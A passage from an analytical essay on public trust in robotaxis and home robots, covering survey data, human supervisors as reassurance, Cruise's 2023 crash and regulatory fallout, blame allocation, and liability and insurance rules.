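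Surveys about home robots are scarcer and older. In a 2017 Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission, only about a quarter of Europeans said they would be comfortable with a robot that gave them services and companionship when they were old or infirm. They had to imagine the robot, since nobody could yet buy one like NEO.

### Whether trust follows performance or exposure

Waymo's record on injuries is now very good, but most Americans either don't know about it or don't believe it. For *Driverless Cars* (2026), YouGov asked 1,112 adult citizens in May, "Which do you think is currently safer to ride in?" Sixty-five per cent chose a car driven by an average person, and 7 per cent chose a driverless car. Those answers are not necessarily wrong, because the question doesn't specify whose driverless car or on what road, but careful doubts about those details can't easily explain such a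 lopsided result.

Public confidence in self-driving cars has hardly moved in recent years. In the motoring club AAA's annual survey, the share of drivers who would trust a self-driving car to carry them was 15 per cent in 2022 (Kelley Blue Book), 9 per cent in 2024 and 13 per cent in 2025 (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) also reports little change in its index, which combines seven questions and is based this year on 2,898 vehicle owners. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) allows a comparison over a shorter period.

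| Survey | What it measures | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | Drivers who would trust a self-driving car to carry them | 15% (2022) | 13% (2025) |
| JD Power | Confidence index, out of 100 | 37 (2023) | 39 (2026) |
| YouGov | People very or somewhat enthusiastic about driverless cars | 25% (September 2025) | 32% (May 2026) |

The rise YouGov found is probably real, since each survey has a margin of error of just under 4 points, but eight months is too short to establish a trend. Learning about the technology doesn't seem to be enough to raise trust either. The share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43 to 58 per cent between 2024 and 2026, while JD Power's index stayed at 39.

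The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports a longer series of surveys with consistent wording. Each year about 2,000 people watch a video explaining the levels of automation, then say how much they would trust a vehicle at each level "in avoiding a crash". The analysis includes only licensed drivers who report at least some understanding of the subject. From 2019 to 2025, these drivers' trust rose for Level 2 cars, which a driver must supervise, and fell for Levels 4 and 5. Their comfort with fully automated taxis also fell.

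This could mean that people want a human supervisor, or that drivers trust what they have used, since most newer cars have Level 2 features. Comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose over the same period, which suggests that familiarity is at least part of the explanation. Trains also run on rails, which makes their automation easier to trust.

People who have ridden in driverless cars are far more positive about them. In the Pew Research Center survey, 40 per cent of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable, against 5 per cent of everyone else. Some of that gap must exist because people who already like the idea are more likely to take a ride.

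InTransition's *Safety Ranks #1 for Consumers of Robotaxis* reports on a 2024 J.D. Power study in which 76 per cent of riders were confident in the technology, compared with 34 per cent of non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20 per cent of people without experience in the general population. Few people choose a city for its robotaxis, so the 14-point gap between the last two groups may be an effect of seeing the cars every day, although the cities may differ in other ways. The 42-point gap between riders and non-riders in cities with robotaxis combines the effect of riding with differences between people who choose to ride and those who don't. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that 83 per cent of riders told the research firm Cox Automotive that their opinion had improved after a ride. Measuring the effect of riding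 properly would require offering free rides to people chosen at random.

Riding could make people much more comfortable even though national figures are flat, because so few people have ridden. If the share of riders rose from 5 to 25 per cent, and riders and non-riders kept their present attitudes, the share of Americans who are extremely or very comfortable would rise only from 7 to about 14 per cent.

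Even the number of riders is uncertain. Cox put it at 18 per cent of Americans, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, while Pew found 5 per cent. Some people may be counting rides in cars that were not self-driving. *I have been in a driverless car… probably!* (Moran, 2026) reports that 11.5 per cent of 1,000 British residents said they had ridden in a self-driving vehicle, but follow-up questions indicated that only 6 per cent had.

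Trust therefore seems to follow exposure more closely than performance. A company could use safety operators for nervous passengers' first rides, but this reason for keeping the operators weakens as people get used to the cars.

### Why more trust isn't always better

*Trust in Automation* (2004), by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, describes trust as an attitude that helps people decide whether to rely on a machine they can't fully understand. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much will use it where it fails or stop watching it, as Rafaela Vasquez did in Tempe, while those who trust it too little will refuse a machine that would have served them better or keep interfering with it.

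Lee and See add that trust should respond to differences in capability (*resolution*) and apply to a particular function at a particular time (*specificity*). A passenger with well-calibrated trust would have been comfortable in a Waymo on a San Francisco street in October 2026, but wary of the same car in freeway roadworks. Someone who trusts or distrusts "driverless cars" in general can't make that distinction.

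People trust self-driving vehicles more for some uses than for others. JD Power found that 54 per cent had high trust in them for picking up food, but only 31 per cent for transporting children. The difference is sensible caution about the consequences of a failure, but it isn't evidence that people know how likely a failure is.

People need information about both the machine and its supervisor to judge how much to trust them. Without figures on how often a car acts on a human answer, a passenger can't tell how much of the safety comes from the software. Most people will never study such figures and have to rely on a regulator. In a poll for the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, 61 per cent said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns about driverless vehicles (*New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles*,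 2026). The group favours such requirements, but if the figure is even roughly right, a credible test might reassure many people without a human supervisor on board.

### How much safer the machine must be

According to Marketplace, 64 per cent of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi wanted it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 participants whether they would accept various frequencies of traffic deaths. Some judged human-driven vehicles and others judged self-driving ones. For people to accept both equally, the self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe, which means 75 to 80 per cent fewer deaths.

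Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would meet a threshold of that size, but the participants judged the risk of death, and Waymo can't yet show a reduction in deaths. The participants also accepted the stated risks as facts, whereas a real company has to persuade people that its figures are true.

Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan offer one explanation for the high demands in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2021). Most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is merely safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves. This is probably only part of the reason, because in the YouGov survey 65 per cent thought a car driven by an average person was safer than a driverless one, not far below the 72 per cent who thought so of a car they drove themselves.

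### When a human in the loop reassures people

Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, said on its podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. He added that this trust is misplaced if the human can't oversee the system effectively. He didn't name the studies he had in mind.

In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 people to choose between predictions from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm about two-thirds of the time, and 7 percentage points more often if they could adjust its answer. But they were less likely to adjust its worst answers, so their final predictions were less accurate. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as a sign that human involvement can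 increase the use of AI while possibly making it less accurate. The experiment is indirect evidence about robotaxis, because participants supervised the algorithm themselves, while a passenger has to trust a stranger to supervise the car.

Evidence about vehicles comes mainly from polls. In Toronto, 64 per cent of people supported letting Waymo test its cars with a human driver, but only 36 per cent supported paid rides without one, according to Head Topics' *Poll*. Some of that gap may be because the second question was about a paid service rather than a test. If price ($20) and waiting time were equal, 71 per cent preferred a human driver and 15 per cent preferred Waymo. When Waymo was $5 cheaper, nearly 60 per cent still chose the driver. Londoners are also more comfortable with self-driving trains if a staff member is on board, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving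 technology*.

It is less clear whether enough passengers would pay for this comfort. At $40 an hour, a safety operator adds about $13 to a 20-minute ride, and the poll tested a price difference of only $5. Waymo sells about 400,000 rides a week with nobody in the driver's seat, so it evidently has customers who don't insist on a safety operator. Remote agents cost about a dollar a ride, which makes them a much cheaper way to reassure the rest.

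That low price creates a risk, because a supervisor who adds little safety may still greatly increase public confidence. Suppose a company advertises its human supervisors and the number of trips doubles, but the supervisors prevent only 5 per cent of injuries. The robots will then cause 90 per cent more injuries (2 × 0.95 = 1.9). The misplaced trust still makes the new passengers safer if they would otherwise have travelled with more dangerous human drivers, but it puts them at greater risk if the robots are worse than those drivers.

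Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that human oversight of government algorithms generally fails to fix the flaws in controversial systems, but makes them look legitimate and shields the people who sell them, as Chiodo and colleagues summarise his work. Robotaxis' remote agents, by contrast, do resolve real problems. But a passenger who hears only that people support the fleet may assume that somebody is watching the road and could brake. Waymo's agents do not watch the road or brake, and the company could tell passengers so plainly.

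### How Cruise lost its permits

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reduce the risk of another crash, but here it made her injuries worse. Engineers who reviewed the crash for Cruise concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

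Cruise staff met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it received the rest ten days later. Cruise replied that it had played the whole video. In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise had hired, reported that staff had tried to show officials all of it but that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted it. Although many people at Cruise already knew about the dragging, nobody at the meetings mentioned it aloud.

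On October 24, 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without drivers. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. Cruise returned to the road in 2024 with safety drivers in its cars.

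In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, so the crash was not the only cause.

The injury may have done as much damage as the concealment. California let Cruise keep operating for three weeks after the crash and suspended it only after learning about the dragging. But the dragging was also the worst thing the car had done, and full disclosure on October 3 might have led to a suspension within days. An injury can also end a company's tests without any concealment, as when Arizona suspended Uber's about a week after the death in Tempe.

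The two kinds of damage need different repairs. Cruise could fix its software and then demonstrate the fix, as California now requires Waymo to do for freeways, but it had no comparable way to prove that its next report would be complete. Safety drivers could reduce the danger from Cruise's cars without making its managers more candid. Regulators depend on companies for video, logs and intervention records, so one misleading account gives them reason to doubt everything else they can't check.

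### Who gets the blame

When a supervised machine hurts someone, people have to divide the blame between the supervisor and the machine. Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues tested how they do this in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020). Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while either a human or a machine was driving and the other could step in. If only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

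The second result matters most for supervision, because a supervisor usually comes under scrutiny only after the machine has failed. The cases were hypothetical and only a few paragraphs long, and a jury hears far more evidence than that. The researchers still worried that juries would be too lenient towards faulty automation, and suggested that governments set safety standards in advance.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already described the pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, even if they had little control over it, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where confusing instruments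 contributed to the operators' mistakes. Laux cites two Boeing crashes that people first blamed on the pilots, before they understood that an automated system had kept pushing the planes' noses down.

The Tempe crash fits her argument only in part. Prosecutors charged Vasquez and not Uber, although Uber had designed the car and the job so that everything depended on her attention. But Vasquez had some control, because she could have watched the road and braked. The agent in Michigan who gave the wrong answer about the school bus may be a better example of the danger. A company could easily call such a mistake human error and retrain the agent, even if the cause was an unclear picture or a badly worded question.

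A fair investigation would establish what the supervisor could see, how much time they had and what power they had to act. If an ordinary trained person would have failed too, the fault lies mainly in the design.

### Who pays

Forty per cent of people in the YouGov survey named confusion over liability as a disadvantage of driverless taxis. The law on who pays an injured person is often clearer than this suggests. An employer normally pays for mistakes its employees make at work, and a manufacturer pays for harm caused by defects in its products. If one company builds the car, runs the service and employs the supervisor, it will usually pay whether the car, the service or the supervisor failed.

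Liability is divided differently when the supervisor is a customer. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for his phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, so the driver's duty to supervise saved it about $86 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which said it would appeal.

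European law is moving more of the burden to manufacturers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Robots already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules. Some countries may well miss the deadline. An injured person there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

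Under both sets of rules, a victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive makes this easier for robots in several ways:

- It states that software is a product, including AI.
- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses.
- A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that it is likely.
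- The manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by later software updates under its control, or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

The directive also limits how much a supervisor's mistake can reduce a manufacturer's liability. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause the harm, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount, although it may be able to recover some of it from the third party. A court can reduce compensation only for the victim's own fault. So a company that sells a household robot could not pay an injured visitor less because the owner should have been watching, but it might pay less if the owner were the one injured.

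### What insurers ask for

Lawmakers set some insurance terms. California requires companies to show they can pay $5 million in damages before they test or deploy automated vehicles. Germany requires the vehicle's insurance to cover its technical supervisor as well, which protects that person from having to pay alone for a mistake. British law lets an insurer limit its cover if the owner changes the software without permission or fails to install a safety-critical update.

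None of these conditions makes an insurer demand that a person watch the car. Insurers' contracts with robotaxi companies are mostly private, so it is hard to know whether any insurers do. An insurer with claims data from millions of miles of driving, such as the data Swiss Re studied for Waymo, can use it to set a price. A company with a new robot has no such data, so having a human supervisor may be its easiest way to get affordable cover.

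### Whether a supervisor protects the company

A supervisor protects a company from liability most reliably by preventing harm. A supervisor who prevents little harm can still reduce what the company pays, but mainly if the company isn't responsible for the supervisor's mistakes, as with Tesla's customer. A company that employs its own supervisors also has to pay for their mistakes. Every recorded answer from a remote agent is possible evidence against the company, and a lawyer can ask why it assigned 43 cars to one person.

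Removing the remote supervisor creates a legal risk. If a serious crash soon follows, the victim's lawyers can argue that the supervisor was a cheap precaution that would have prevented the crash, and that the company dropped it to save money. The company would need good evidence that the supervisor had made no difference. Keeping an unnecessary supervisor costs the company a little more per ride, but nobody sues over it. A cautious legal department will therefore probably advise keeping remote supervisors long after the engineers stop thinking they are needed.

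This reasoning is weaker for putting a safety operator in every car, which costs far more. It is also weaker if the company's own tests show that its supervisors miss most faults. Their presence is then a poor defence, and advertising them as a safeguard could count against the company.
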